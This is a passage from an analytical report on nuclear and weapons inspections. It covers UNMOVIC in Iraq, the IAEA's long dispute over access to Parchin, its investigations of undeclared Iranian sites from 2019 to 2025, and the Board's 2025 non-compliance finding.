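Iraq therefore had a legitimate reason to fear some of the inspections after 1996, although the eavesdropping cannot excuse its obstruction in earlier years. The eavesdropping also hurt the inspectorate, because Iraq could now cite a real example whenever it wanted to refuse access.

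The UN designed UNMOVIC to avoid a repeat. Its inspectors had to be UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had borrowed most of its experts from governments. In his 2000 lecture, Blix promised that UNMOVIC would not eavesdrop electronically, even if the Council's resolutions might allow it. Governments could pass intelligence to UNMOVIC through a senior official but should not expect any in return. Critics thought this would give governments less reason to share what they knew. About a dozen countries had provided information by the end of February 2003. Blix told the Council in March that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

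Iraq still complained about spying after the reforms. In his letter about the first palace visit, Aldouri warned that UNMOVIC might become a "spying eye" for the United States, Britain and Israel. Blix conceded in January that he might not defend every question his inspectors had asked, but said Iraq knew that they did not serve intelligence purposes.

### Why full access did not settle the dispute

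On the main question, the inspectors' findings in 2003 were close to what the Iraq Survey Group reported a year and a half later. UNMOVIC had found no active programmes to make chemical or biological weapons, and the IAEA had found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors had also identified the missile that broke the range limit and started to destroy it. This took 16 weeks, with about 100 UNMOVIC inspectors in the country at a time.

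The United States and its allies on the Council were not persuaded. In March 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US national security adviser, had said that Saddam did not want inspections because "he's got something to hide". If refusing inspections is a sign of guilt, accepting them should count as at least a small sign of innocence. After the war, Duelfer called Iraq's admission of inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles, according to PBS (2004). But the sign was weak at the time, because a government that had such weapons and faced invasion might also have admitted inspectors and relied on hiding the weapons well.

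A search that finds nothing should reassure people more if inspectors were likely to find whatever was there. Suppose that two governments are both 80 percent sure that Iraq has hidden weapons. The first thinks that 16 weeks of inspections would have a 90 percent chance of finding them, while the second puts the chance at only 20 percent. When the inspectors find no hidden stocks, the first government's suspicion should fall to about 29 percent, but the second's only to about 76 percent. These numbers are invented, but governments did disagree in this way. Squassoni concluded that judgements of Iraq's compliance may have depended less on the evidence than on assumptions about how well inspections worked.

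The Council had also never settled how much an unanswered question about the past should count. RFE/RL reported in January that Russia and China wanted to give the inspectors more time. Another member said Iraq's disarmament could not be resolved peacefully without "100 percent cooperation". ElBaradei thought he could give credible assurances on nuclear weapons within a few months. For chemical and biological weapons, inspectors needed evidence of what Iraq had done in 1991, and the best remaining sources were the people who had done it.

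Iraq began sending UNMOVIC lists of those people in February. Some of them had helped to destroy the anthrax, but the inspectors left on 18 March before they could interview them. The invasion began the next day.

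## Getting evidence from a military site after years of delay: Parchin

The IAEA waited more than three and a half years to enter a single building at Parchin, a large military-industrial complex about 30 kilometres south-east of Tehran, and by then Iran had rebuilt much of the site. By comparison, UN inspectors waited two minutes to enter one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in December 2002.

Parchin holds ordinary military secrets. Its buildings have housed mixers for the solid fuel used in ballistic missiles, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 24, 2025* (2025). The IAEA had no right to see those buildings, but it suspected that another part of the complex had once held equipment for developing a nuclear weapon.

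### A cylinder installed in 2000

In an implosion bomb, conventional explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium from all sides at once. If the squeeze is uneven, the bomb fails. Designers can test the squeeze without a nuclear explosion by blasting a dummy core made of another dense material and recording its shape with very fast instruments. A steel chamber can contain the blast from these tests, which are called hydrodynamic tests.

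The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) explains why the agency suspected such a chamber at Parchin. Member states had given the agency information, including satellite images, that Iran installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then put up a building around it. Other information suggested that the cylinder matched a chamber described in a foreign expert's publications and could contain the blast from up to 70 kilograms of explosives. Iran had apparently used the building until late 2003.

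The expert had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran confirmed that he was in Iran between 1996 and 2001 but said he worked on nanodiamonds, microscopic diamonds that can form when explosives go off in a closed vessel. An explosives chamber could therefore have had an innocent use, but Iran said the building had always been used to store chemicals for making explosives.

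Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005. In January Iran let them choose one of four areas that interested them, and they entered five buildings there. They saw other buildings in November. They noticed nothing unusual on either visit, and their samples showed no nuclear material. But the agency had not yet identified the building with the suspected chamber, and neither visit included it. The visits gave inspectors very little information about the rest of the large complex.

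### Refusal and rebuilding, 2012–2015

The IAEA asked to visit Parchin during talks with Iran at the end of January 2012 and again on 20 and 21 February. Iran refused both times, which the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, called "disappointing" in a statement (IAEA, 2012).

Iran argued that Parchin was a conventional military site and therefore outside the IAEA's mandate. Its 1974 safeguards agreement gave this argument some support, because it provides for routine inspections where there is declared nuclear material, and Parchin had none. The Additional Protocol would have given inspectors a clearer basis for access, but Iran had stopped applying it in 2006. However, in June 2010 the Security Council had required Iran to give the IAEA access without delay to all the sites it asked for. Iran's argument also assumed that it had not tested parts of a nuclear weapon in the building, which the agency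 needed to go in to check.

Iran and the IAEA held ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 on a procedure for settling this and the agency's other questions about weapons work. They agreed on nothing. Meanwhile, the agency watched the site on commercial satellite images, which appeared to show that Iran had:

- covered the main building with a shroud
- removed, replaced or refurbished its outer walls and replaced part of the roof
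- let large amounts of liquid run out of it
- demolished five other buildings or structures nearby
- scraped and landscaped the ground over a wide area, much of which it had asphalted by May 2013

According to the IAEA, all this activity happened after it first asked to see this particular location. Iran could have postponed the work until inspectors had visited, with little risk to its security. That makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, but doesn't rule it out, because armies do renovate old buildings and no satellite image could show what the liquid was or what went into the skips.

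Iran may also have cleaned the building years earlier. The IAEA had information that when Iran halted the AMAD Plan, its coordinated weapons project, in late 2003, it cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of their purpose. Anyone entering in 2015 might therefore be looking for traces that had survived both that clean-up and another after February 2012.

### How environmental sampling works

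What inspectors could still hope to find was dust. People who work with uranium spread microscopic particles of it, which settle in cracks and drains and stay there after the equipment has gone. Tariq Rauf, in *Environmental Sampling in Iran*, described how the IAEA collects and tests such particles. Rauf had been a senior IAEA official and was then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The procedure runs as follows:

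1. Inspectors wipe small squares of fabric over walls, floors, doors, cracks, machinery and drains. Each kit contains six sterile squares, called swipes, in a sterile bag.
2. They put the used swipes back in the bag. They fill at least three or four bags at each location and seal them on the spot.
3. At the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, staff repack the swipes in a sterile room and label them only with numbers, so that the analysts do not know where they came from.
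4. The agency analyses one set itself and sends two or three others to laboratories picked at random from a network of 18 in nine countries.
5. The laboratories search the swipes with electron microscopes and mass spectrometers, which can detect billionths of a gram of uranium or plutonium. They also measure its isotopes, which show whether anyone has enriched the uranium.
6. The agency accepts a finding only if the laboratories' results match.

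Splitting the samples protects both sides, because no laboratory could invent a result on its own if its country were hostile to Iran, or hide one if its country were friendly. Rauf suggested that inspectors could also leave a sealed bag of samples at the IAEA's office in Iran, in case of a later dispute.

He was confident that cleaning would not defeat this method. No state, he wrote, could be sure of erasing every sign of nuclear material from a place where it had used some. That is probably right about washing, but Iran had done a good deal more than wash. A rough formula shows the difference:

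chance of finding at least one particle = 1 − (1 − share of particles the swipes pick up)^(number of particles left)

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the swipes pick up 2 percent of the particles in a room. If scrubbing leaves 100 particles out of 100,000, the inspectors still have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If replacing the walls and part of the roof then leaves only ten, the chance falls to 18 percent. Iran could not have been certain of removing everything, as Rauf said, but it could have made detection much less likely.

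A second difficulty was that hydrodynamic tests do not need uranium. The dummy core can be made of a substitute such as tungsten, which has many ordinary military uses. Even a perfect search for uranium could have missed tests that used a substitute.

### Who took the samples

The deadlock ended with the nuclear deal. On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and the six powers concluded the JCPOA, Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a separate "Road-map" for resolving the questions about past weapons work by the end of the year. It referred to a further arrangement for Parchin, which the two sides did not publish. It also committed the agency to keep taking Iran's security concerns into account.

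Iranians, not IAEA inspectors, took the samples at Parchin in mid-September. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, Olli Heinonen, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department until 2010, described what outsiders knew about the procedure. Inspectors directed the work without being physically present, and the Iranians filmed it. It was unclear whether the inspectors watched live from elsewhere or received recordings and then told the Iranians where to swipe.

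Iran's atomic energy organisation also said that no IAEA officials had been there, but Amano vouched for the "integrity of the sampling process and the authenticity of the samples", as quoted in News Sniffer's *IAEA completes investigation into Iran's nuclear past*, an archived news article. His report to the Board, circulated with the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015), described the work as consistent with standard practice and "under full Agency monitoring". The agency later added that it had made sure the samples came from the right location and had tracked them afterwards.

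Before the sampling, Rauf had defended letting Iranians do it, calling this unusual but technically sound. He thought Iran had a fair reason to want it, since an inspector's clothes can carry traces of uranium from a nuclear site in another country, as had happened in a few cases. Clean overalls might also have dealt with that problem. But Rauf was describing Iranian technicians who used the agency's own kits in the "direct line of sight" of inspectors in the room. If the inspectors were somewhere else, as Heinonen and the Iranians said, his argument doesn't cover what happened.

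Heinonen and David Albright, whose institute published the criticism, worried about the precedent as well as the samples. If Iran could do the sampling at Parchin, it could ask to do the same at any other military site while the JCPOA was in force.

With sealed kits and a continuous film, inspectors could be fairly sure that a given swipe had touched a given wall and that nobody had swapped the bag afterwards. The IAEA's assurances mostly concern these two points. But a camera is a poor substitute for walking round a room, where an inspector can notice fresh plaster behind a door or a drain that is not on the plan, and swipe it before anyone has time to react. If recordings went back and forth, the Iranians would have known in advance which surfaces interested the agency.

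The results were hard to reconcile with Iran's account, which suggests that Iran did not hand over clean swipes from somewhere else. The results cannot show whether the swipes came from the places most likely to hold evidence.

### Amano's visit

Amano and Tero Varjoranta, the head of safeguards, went to the building on 20 September. They were the first IAEA officials to see that location. They found the building empty, with no chamber inside. It had signs of recent renovation, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete.

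The visit did settle one small matter. In August the agency had reported from satellite images that Iran seemed to have built an extension at the site since May, according to Ynet's *IAEA*. That suspicion had reached the Board and the newspapers, but the agency was no longer concerned after the two men looked at the extension from the ground.

Finding the room empty settled much less, because it showed only that the cylinder was not there on 20 September 2015, twelve years after Iran had supposedly stopped using the building.

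### What the samples and the old photographs showed

The IAEA published its conclusions on 2 December. In a footnote, it reported that the laboratories had found two particles of natural (unenriched) uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. The agency considered two such particles too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material.

In June 2016 The Wall Street Journal reported that US officials thought the particles probably came from past nuclear weapons work, according to *Uranium Particles at Parchin Indicate Possible Undeclared Iranian Nuclear Activities* (2016), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think-tank. The officials may have been right, since two particles are about what one would expect to find after a thorough renovation of a contaminated building. But one would expect the same if a technician had walked in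 wearing shoes from a uranium laboratory, so the agency's caution was justified.

The more important result was that the laboratories found no explosive compounds or ingredients that would have indicated long-term storage. Iran said it had stored chemicals for explosives in the building for years, and if it had, the swipes might have picked up traces of them. Their absence counts against Iran's account, but less than it first appears to. New walls and a washed floor would remove chemical traces as well as uranium, so if Iran's account was true, the renovation had damaged the evidence for it.

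The better evidence came from old photographs, because Iran could replace walls and scrape away soil but could not alter a picture in a foreign company's archive. At a meeting on 14 October 2015, Iran disputed the agency's satellite images by producing an aerial photograph. The agency then obtained more satellite images from different sources, one of them commercial. These supported the earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had been at the location in the summer of 2000.

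The IAEA concluded that its information "does not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building". It also judged that Iran's work at the site since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. It did not conclude that Iran had carried out hydrodynamic tests at Parchin.

Sceptics took that as an admission. Truthout's *IAEA's Final Report on Iran Nuclear Program Defends Discredited Parchin Cylinder Claims* argued that the agency had in effect withdrawn its claim that the cylinder was linked to such tests. Amano had found no chamber or equipment for one, and the laboratories had found almost no uranium. Some sceptics doubted that the chamber had ever existed.

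They were right that nobody had confirmed what the cylinder was for. The agency relied on information from governments, some of them Iran's enemies, and a satellite picture of a large cylinder does not show what is inside it. But "withdrawn" is too strong, because the final report still discusses the cylinder under the heading of hydrodynamic experiments and repeats that the cylinder matched the expert's design. The new images made it harder to argue that there had been no cylinder. The empty building is also poor evidence that there was never a chamber, since Iran had years in which it could have removed one.

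### Closing the file

Parchin was one of twelve subjects in the assessment. From all twelve, the agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain technical skills. The agency had no credible signs that Iran had done any such work after 2009 or had ever diverted nuclear material for it.

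Iran had not been fully open on the other subjects either. When the agency asked about its computer models of explosions, Iran replied that they had conventional military uses, which were not relevant to the agency, and that it could not discuss them. It had made the same argument about the building at Parchin. The agency concluded from its other information that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device both before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009, although the calculations were incomplete.

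On 15 December 2015, the date set in the Road-map that July, the Board adopted by consensus a resolution closing its consideration of the matter. The agency correctly reported that Iran had carried out every step in the Road-map on time. But the steps were actions such as handing over documents and attending meetings, and Iran could complete them all without giving a believable account of the building.

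There was a reasonable case for stopping there. The suspected tests were at least twelve years old, Iran had already altered the site, and another visit would probably have found nothing new. In exchange, the JCPOA was about to bring back the Additional Protocol and set a deadline for future disputes over access. A longer fight over Parchin could have put that at risk. But the Board closed the file even though Iran had refused access for years, rebuilt the site in the meantime and given an account that the evidence did not support. That could give some encouragement to a government thinking of doing the same.

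### Bombed and rebuilt, 2024–2026

Israel bombed a site at Parchin called Taleghan 2 on 25 October 2024. Western intelligence had linked the site to tests for nuclear detonations more than twenty years earlier, which Iran denies. Iran International's *Iran rebuilding at nuclear site with alleged weapons past, think tank says* (2025) reported that nobody struck it again in the June 2025 war, although Israel hit Parchin's missile buildings. The reports of its reconstruction don't connect Taleghan 2 to the building that Amano visited, so the two should not be assumed to be the same, and the new work cannot settle the old dispute.

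Iran was rebuilding by mid-May 2025. In *Recent Satellite Imagery shows the Construction of a Concrete Sarcophagus*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) identified a metal cylinder 36 metres long and at least 12 metres wide in images from that autumn. It nearly filled the new arched building around it. They thought it resembled a vessel for containing explosions, possibly for experiments useful in nuclear weapons development. If so, Iran was building a much larger version of the kind of vessel whose presence at Parchin it had denied for years. But a resemblance in satellite images is weak evidence of what the cylinder is, and in *Imagery Update* (2026) they wrote that they could not determine the facility's purpose.

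Within weeks, nobody could see the cylinder. Workers poured a concrete shell over the building in December and January, then buried it under earth. Iran also built a high wall around the site and set up anti-aircraft guns nearby. These measures would hide a weapons laboratory, but they would also protect any valuable building from bombs. Iran had good reason to expect bombing, and the United States and Israel did go to war with it on 28 February 2026.

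The next strike came in the second week of March. *Did B-2s Just Drop GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrators* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported that satellite images showed three large holes in a neat row on top of the buried building. Israel said it had carried out the attack. Trevithick and Altman noted that the holes resembled those left by the largest American bunker-busting bomb, which Israel does not have, but they could not rule out smaller bombs.

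On 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in which Iran promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was. CNN was the first to report repairs at Taleghan 2, which were visible in images from late June and early July. Whether the repairs broke the promise depends on whether Taleghan 2 was part of the nuclear programme, which Iran and the IAEA had argued over in 2012. Outlook India's *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Nuclear Programme After US Strikes* noted that the images did not prove Iran had resumed weapons work, and that the IAEA said only renewed inspections could verify Iran's intentions.

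CNN had been lucky to get the pictures. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran May Be Rebuilding Some of Its Nuclear Facilities* reports that satellite companies had withheld images of the region for weeks at the US government's request. They lifted the restrictions briefly, then reimposed some of them when American military operations resumed. The IAEA had depended on commercial images to monitor Parchin during the years when Iran kept it out, but in 2026 the United States, one of Iran's opponents in the war, could get companies to withhold them.

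By 13 September, dump trucks, cranes and concrete mixers were at work all over the site, and Iran had covered the buried building with a tarpaulin, according to The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show Iran rapidly working to rebuild nuclear site*. The Institute for Science and International Security, which analysed the images, could not say why Iran kept rebuilding it, and the tarpaulin hid work that might have shown the reason.

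## Pressing for access to undeclared locations: Iran, 2019 to June 2025

After the IAEA's Board closed its file on Iran's past weapons work in December 2015, the agency still had to check that Iran had declared all its nuclear material. On 27 September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. The agency could not confirm this at first, so it monitored the warehouse through commercial satellite images without raising the matter with Iran. From early November the images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground.

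In January 2019 the IAEA asked Iran whether it had kept nuclear material there, and Iran said it had not. Inspectors visited on 22 February, and their samples contained many particles of natural uranium that seemed to come from chemical processing. By August the agency had also asked Iran about three other places. Much of what is publicly known about the four locations comes from the agency's assessment of 31 May 2025, published in Chinese as *与伊朗伊斯兰共和国缔结的《不扩散核武器条约》相关保障协定* (2025).

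### What the agency suspected

The IAEA described its suspicions about the three other places in a report of 5 June 2020. At Varamin, Iran might have processed uranium ore in 2003, including by fluorination, which is needed to make the gas that centrifuges enrich. At Marivan, a site near the town of Abadeh, it might have tested conventional explosives outdoors in 2003 and prepared to use neutron detectors, which have little purpose in a test of ordinary munitions. At the third place, somebody might have drilled a disc of natural uranium metal in 2002 or 2003 and treated the metal with hydrogen.

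The agency worked out that this third place was Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran. Iran had demolished all the buildings there and levelled the ground by March 2004, three months before inspectors first visited. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) reports that the clean-up was so thorough that inspectors could not take useful samples, and that Iran would not let them see the rubble it had carted away. Iran said the city had taken the land for an expressway.

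In 2020 the agency therefore saw "no verification value" in another visit to Lavisan-Shian. Instead, it searched for the disc in September 2020 and November 2021 at a declared laboratory in Iran that had made similar ones. It did not find the disc and could not rule out that Iran had melted it down and added the metal to its declared stock.

### The letters of 2020

Iran did not answer the agency's questions about the three places. On 26 and 27 January 2020, the agency notified Iran under the Additional Protocol that inspectors wanted to take samples at Varamin and Marivan. Iran replied orally on 27 January that it could not admit them. In a letter the next day, it said it "will not recognize any allegation on past activities" and was not obliged to respond to such allegations. It cited the JCPOA and the Board's resolution of December 2015.

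On 31 January the agency answered that its requests were based on the safeguards agreement and the Protocol, not on the JCPOA. Rafael Grossi then met the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Vienna, and the agency's head of safeguards held talks in Tehran in April and May. On 21 May the agency sent Iran more of the information behind its questions. Some of it was public, and some Iran itself had given inspectors in 2003.

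Iran's next letter, on 2 June, was softer. Iran wrote that it was "willing to satisfy the Agency's requests as it did in the past", but that "legal ambiguities and concerns" remained. It added that, because it accepted so many other inspections, its position on a "non-urgent issue should not be called as 'denial'". The agency replied on 4 June that there were no legal ambiguities. The next day it reported to the Board that Iran had "denied access" for more than four months.

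The wording mattered because denying access would breach the Protocol, while an unfinished discussion might not. The agency had the better case, because the Protocol normally requires only 24 hours' notice of a visit. A state that is still asking for clarification four months later has refused access, even if it describes its position differently.

### A legal objection to visiting a farm and a desert

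On 17 June, Iran's ambassador to the agency explained the "ambiguities" to the Board (Gharib Abadi, 2020, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kazem Gharib Abadi*). He argued that information from secret intelligence operations could not create obligations for Iran. He also feared "an endless process" of answering fabricated allegations about matters the Board had closed in 2015.

Iran objected here to the agency's right to ask, whereas at Parchin it had made a plain secrecy claim. Gharib Abadi did not argue that Varamin and Marivan held military secrets, and he reminded the Board that briefings had described one as a farm and the other as a desert. Managed access could not have settled the dispute, because Iran was not objecting to what inspectors might see.

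Iran's objection did involve security indirectly. Gharib Abadi said that no country opens its territory because of "continuous allegations provided by its own enemy". The worry was reasonable, since a hostile government could keep passing tips to the agency until inspectors had toured much of the country. But the agency was asking for two visits, and by Gharib Abadi's count Iran had accepted 33 under the Protocol in 2019. The Protocol also does not bar the agency from using intelligence. It gives the state a chance to answer the agency's questions first, and Iran had not taken that chance.

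An innocent state could have opened a farm to inspectors much more easily than a missile factory, so this refusal was more suspicious than the one at Parchin. But Iran had a believable fear of setting a precedent, which made the refusal less suspicious than it would otherwise have been.

On 19 June the Board voted 25 to 2, with seven abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate fully, according to The Iran Primer. China and Russia voted against.

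Grossi went to Tehran in August and reached an agreement on the 26th. In a joint statement published by the IAEA (2020), Iran and the agency described Iran as "voluntarily providing" access to the two locations. The agency said that, based on the information it then had, it had no further questions for Iran and no requests to visit other undeclared places. It also promised to keep taking Iran's security concerns into account. The word "voluntarily" let Iran maintain that it had never been obliged to open the sites, while the agency gained access without giving up its own legal position. The agency's assurance that it had no further requests partly answered Iran's fear of an endless process.

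### How long the inspectors waited

The agency's 2025 assessment gives dates from which the delays can be calculated:

| Location | First raised | Signs of clean-up | Inspectors' visit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | May 2003, in public sources | December 2003 to March 2004 | 28 June 2004 | About 13 months |
| Turquzabad | September 2018, in public sources | July 2018 to February 2019 | 22 February 2019 | About 5 months |
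| Marivan | 17 July 2019, by the IAEA | July to December 2019; December 2020 to January 2021 | 27 August 2020 | About 13 months |
| Varamin | August 2019, by the IAEA | January to May 2004 | 28 September 2020 | About 13 months |

An earlier IAEA report dates the Varamin samples to August 2020. The September date is more likely because, according to Crisis Group, Grossi told the Board in September that inspectors had visited one site and would visit the other later that month.

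Iran kept inspectors out of Marivan for seven months and Varamin for eight after the formal requests of January 2020. The delay at Varamin probably made little difference to the inspection, because Iran had demolished most of the buildings there 16 years earlier.

At Marivan, most of the damage came before the agency formally requested access. Demolition of the support buildings began in July 2019, immediately after the agency told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. The agency asked Iran to stop on 17 July, but the demolition continued until December. The formal request followed in January 2020. The agency could have made it in July, because the Protocol lets it request access without first putting its questions to the state when delay would defeat the purpose of a visit.

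Inspectors could not enter the control bunker at Marivan's explosives test area during their visit, and by the end of January 2021 the bunker was gone.

### Uranium at all three sites

Inspectors found processed uranium at each of the three sites they sampled. Varamin had particles of natural uranium, and Marivan had depleted uranium, which contains less of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. Turquzabad had several kinds, including low-enriched particles with up to 18 percent uranium-235. The laboratories had found only two particles at Parchin.

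Iran had an innocent account of each place, and the IAEA explained in May 2022 why it did not accept them:

- Iran said Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial chemical, until 2004. Neither the satellite images nor the samples supported this.
- Iran said the support area at Marivan had served a foreign-run mine and had stood abandoned from 1994 to 2018. Satellite images showed activity there in those years. The foreign government said that Iran's information showed no link between the mine and the uranium.
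- Iran suggested that scrap equipment from its declared nuclear plants might have contaminated Turquzabad. The agency took samples at two of those plants and judged the explanation "not technically credible".

Iran also called the agency's photographs of the Marivan bunkers "fabricated", although they matched both the satellite images and what inspectors had seen there.

### How two queries ended without answers

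In January 2022 the IAEA told Iran that its questions about Lavisan-Shian were "no longer outstanding at that stage". It had concluded that Iran had drilled at least one undeclared uranium disc there. The agency said it stopped pursuing the questions because further efforts were unlikely to succeed, given that Iran was providing too little information, the site had been levelled and many years had passed.

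The Marivan query ended in May 2023. Iran said the depleted uranium might have come from another country's mining in the 1960s and 1970s. The agency called this a "possible" explanation, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. The agency still held that Iran had carried out explosive tests there in preparation for using neutron detectors.

The agency later stressed that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved". The distinction is correct, but Iran could still say publicly that two of the four cases were over. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran had helped to end the agency's questions by demolishing the site and staying silent.

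### What the agency concluded in May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's undeclared nuclear material. His report went well beyond the suspicions of 2020.

The agency concluded that Iran had about 10 kilograms of undeclared natural uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian in 2002 and 2003. Iran drilled and processed some of the metal at least twice to make explosively driven neutron sources, small devices that release the neutrons needed to start a bomb's chain reaction. It built these into scaled implosion systems and tested them with explosives on 15 February and 3 July 2003.

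Iran carried out several explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It also planned to make neutron sources there and to measure their output in later tests. The agency did not know whether those later tests took place.

Varamin was an undeclared pilot plant that operated from 1999 to 2003. It processed uranium ore into uranium oxide and possibly, on a laboratory scale, into the compounds used for enrichment. When Iran closed the plant, it packed equipment and material into 13 containers and labelled five of them "essential". The agency concluded that these containers eventually went to Turquzabad.

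From 2009 to 2018, Iran used Turquzabad to store unknown nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. In 2018 it dismantled some containers there and probably moved others intact. The agency did not know where their contents were, and it could not explain where the low-enriched uranium particles had come from.

It also found that some uranium was missing from Iran's accounts. In the 1990s the declared laboratory that made the metal discs had used imported uranium with a known level of uranium-236, an isotope almost absent from natural uranium. In 2022 Iran dissolved about 300 kilograms of the laboratory's leftover metal and waste at a plant in Esfahan. The uranium-236 level in the tank was too low, which meant that other uranium had diluted it. The agency could therefore calculate how much had really come from the laboratory:

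laboratory uranium = all uranium in the tank × (uranium-236 level in the tank ÷ original uranium-236 level)

To use invented numbers, if the tank held 200 kilograms of uranium and the uranium-236 level was nine-tenths of the original, then 180 kilograms came from the laboratory and 20 from elsewhere. Iran said that such tanks often contain leftovers from earlier work. Those leftovers could explain the extra uranium, but not why the laboratory's waste held less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003. The waste had been under the agency's seal since then, so the agency concluded that the original declaration was wrong. Particles with the same isotopic signature had turned up at Turquzabad.

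The agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It had no credible sign that such a programme was continuing. It found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, but left Marivan out of that finding, probably because it could show only that Iran had planned to use nuclear material there. It could not tell whether Iran had used up the undeclared material, mixed it with declared stocks or still kept it outside safeguards.

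Iran thought the report was far too broad, while Albright and colleagues thought it was too narrow because it said little about roughly 15 other major sites of the old weapons project.

### Iran's defence

On 3 June, Iran published a detailed reply, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which made four main arguments.

Iran blamed sabotage for the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad. On 28 May its officials had told the agency about a secret network of Iranians and foreigners that might have planted it. They showed official documents, Western media material and two printed emails. Sabotage is conceivable, since Israeli agents stole Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. But Iran first offered this explanation in March 2022, three years after the visit to Turquzabad, and never produced evidence that anyone had planted uranium.

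Turquzabad had an unusual number of security cameras, so the agency asked whether they had filmed the saboteurs. Iran answered that it had installed them only after Netanyahu's speech. The agency said that published photographs, some from Iranian media, showed the cameras there earlier. Iran denied that any such photographs existed. Sabotage also would not explain the agency's other evidence about Varamin, including its records of the equipment Iran had packed up.

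Iran's second complaint was that the evidence came from Israel, its "arch enemy". The agency acknowledged using information from third parties, but it had checked some of it independently. It located Marivan by matching the shapes of mountains in ground photographs with satellite images, and its own inspectors collected the uranium particles, which Iran's complaint does not explain. The complaint is stronger against details such as the dates of the 2003 tests or the labels on the containers, because outsiders cannot examine the documents behind them.

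Iran also argued that the Board had closed all these matters in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls this argument unconvincing, because the agency was doing its normal job of accounting for nuclear material. Iran had agreed in the August 2020 joint statement that the questions concerned only material and activities covered by safeguards. Iran had some reason to complain that the new report returned to implosion tests, a subject of the 2015 assessment. But closing a discussion of past weapons work does not release a state from its duty to declare uranium, and the agency had found the particles after 2015.

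Iran's last argument was based on the number of inspections it received. In 2024 it received 493 of the 682 inspections (72 percent) in the 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force, although it had only 21 of the group's 100 nuclear facilities. Iran also quoted the agency's conclusion that its "declared nuclear material" had remained in peaceful use. The figures show substantial cooperation at declared sites, but the dispute was about undeclared material, and inspectors could not learn from hundreds of visits to known enrichment plants where the containers from Turquzabad had gone.

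### The finding of 12 June 2025

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Britain, France, Germany and the United States had proposed the resolution, and the UK government (2025) told the Board that Iran had an "extensive record of obstruction, concealment, deception".

In the resolution, published by the IAEA, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities" constitute "non-compliance with its obligations under its Safeguards Agreement". It did not find that Iran was building a bomb.

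That was enough because Article 3 of the agreement requires Iran and the agency to cooperate in carrying out safeguards. The Board could establish a breach of that duty largely from letters, dates and unanswered questions, without proving what Iran had done with the uranium or what it intended. This also made the finding less dependent on intelligence from Israel.

The Board also found, under Article 19, that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The article does not require proof of diversion, although Iran was right that nobody had reported one. If proof were required, a state could avoid a finding by hiding the evidence.

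In the resolution, the Board said the matter raised questions for the Security Council but left the timing of a formal report for later. Diplomats told Reuters that referring Iran to the Council would take a second resolution, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. In 2005 and 2006 the Board had taken a little over four months to go from a finding of non-compliance to a referral, but this time Israel attacked Iran the morning after the first resolution.

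## Judging a refusal based on war and essential security: Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day of the Board's non-compliance finding, Iran told the IAEA that it had a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the agency cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States attacked three facilities on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

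Iran had previously refused access by citing military secrets or disputing the agency's right to ask, but now it could cite a war. The new refusal also covered more important sites, because the bombed sites included declared enrichment plants that inspectors had visited for years.

### A law, an agreement and a cancellation

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The IAEA later reported that he had also pressed for an agreement on how inspections could continue, because the law might disrupt them.

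Grossi asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and offered to take Iran's security concerns into account when arranging visits. The agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect within a month whether a state has diverted enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, so a check was already overdue.

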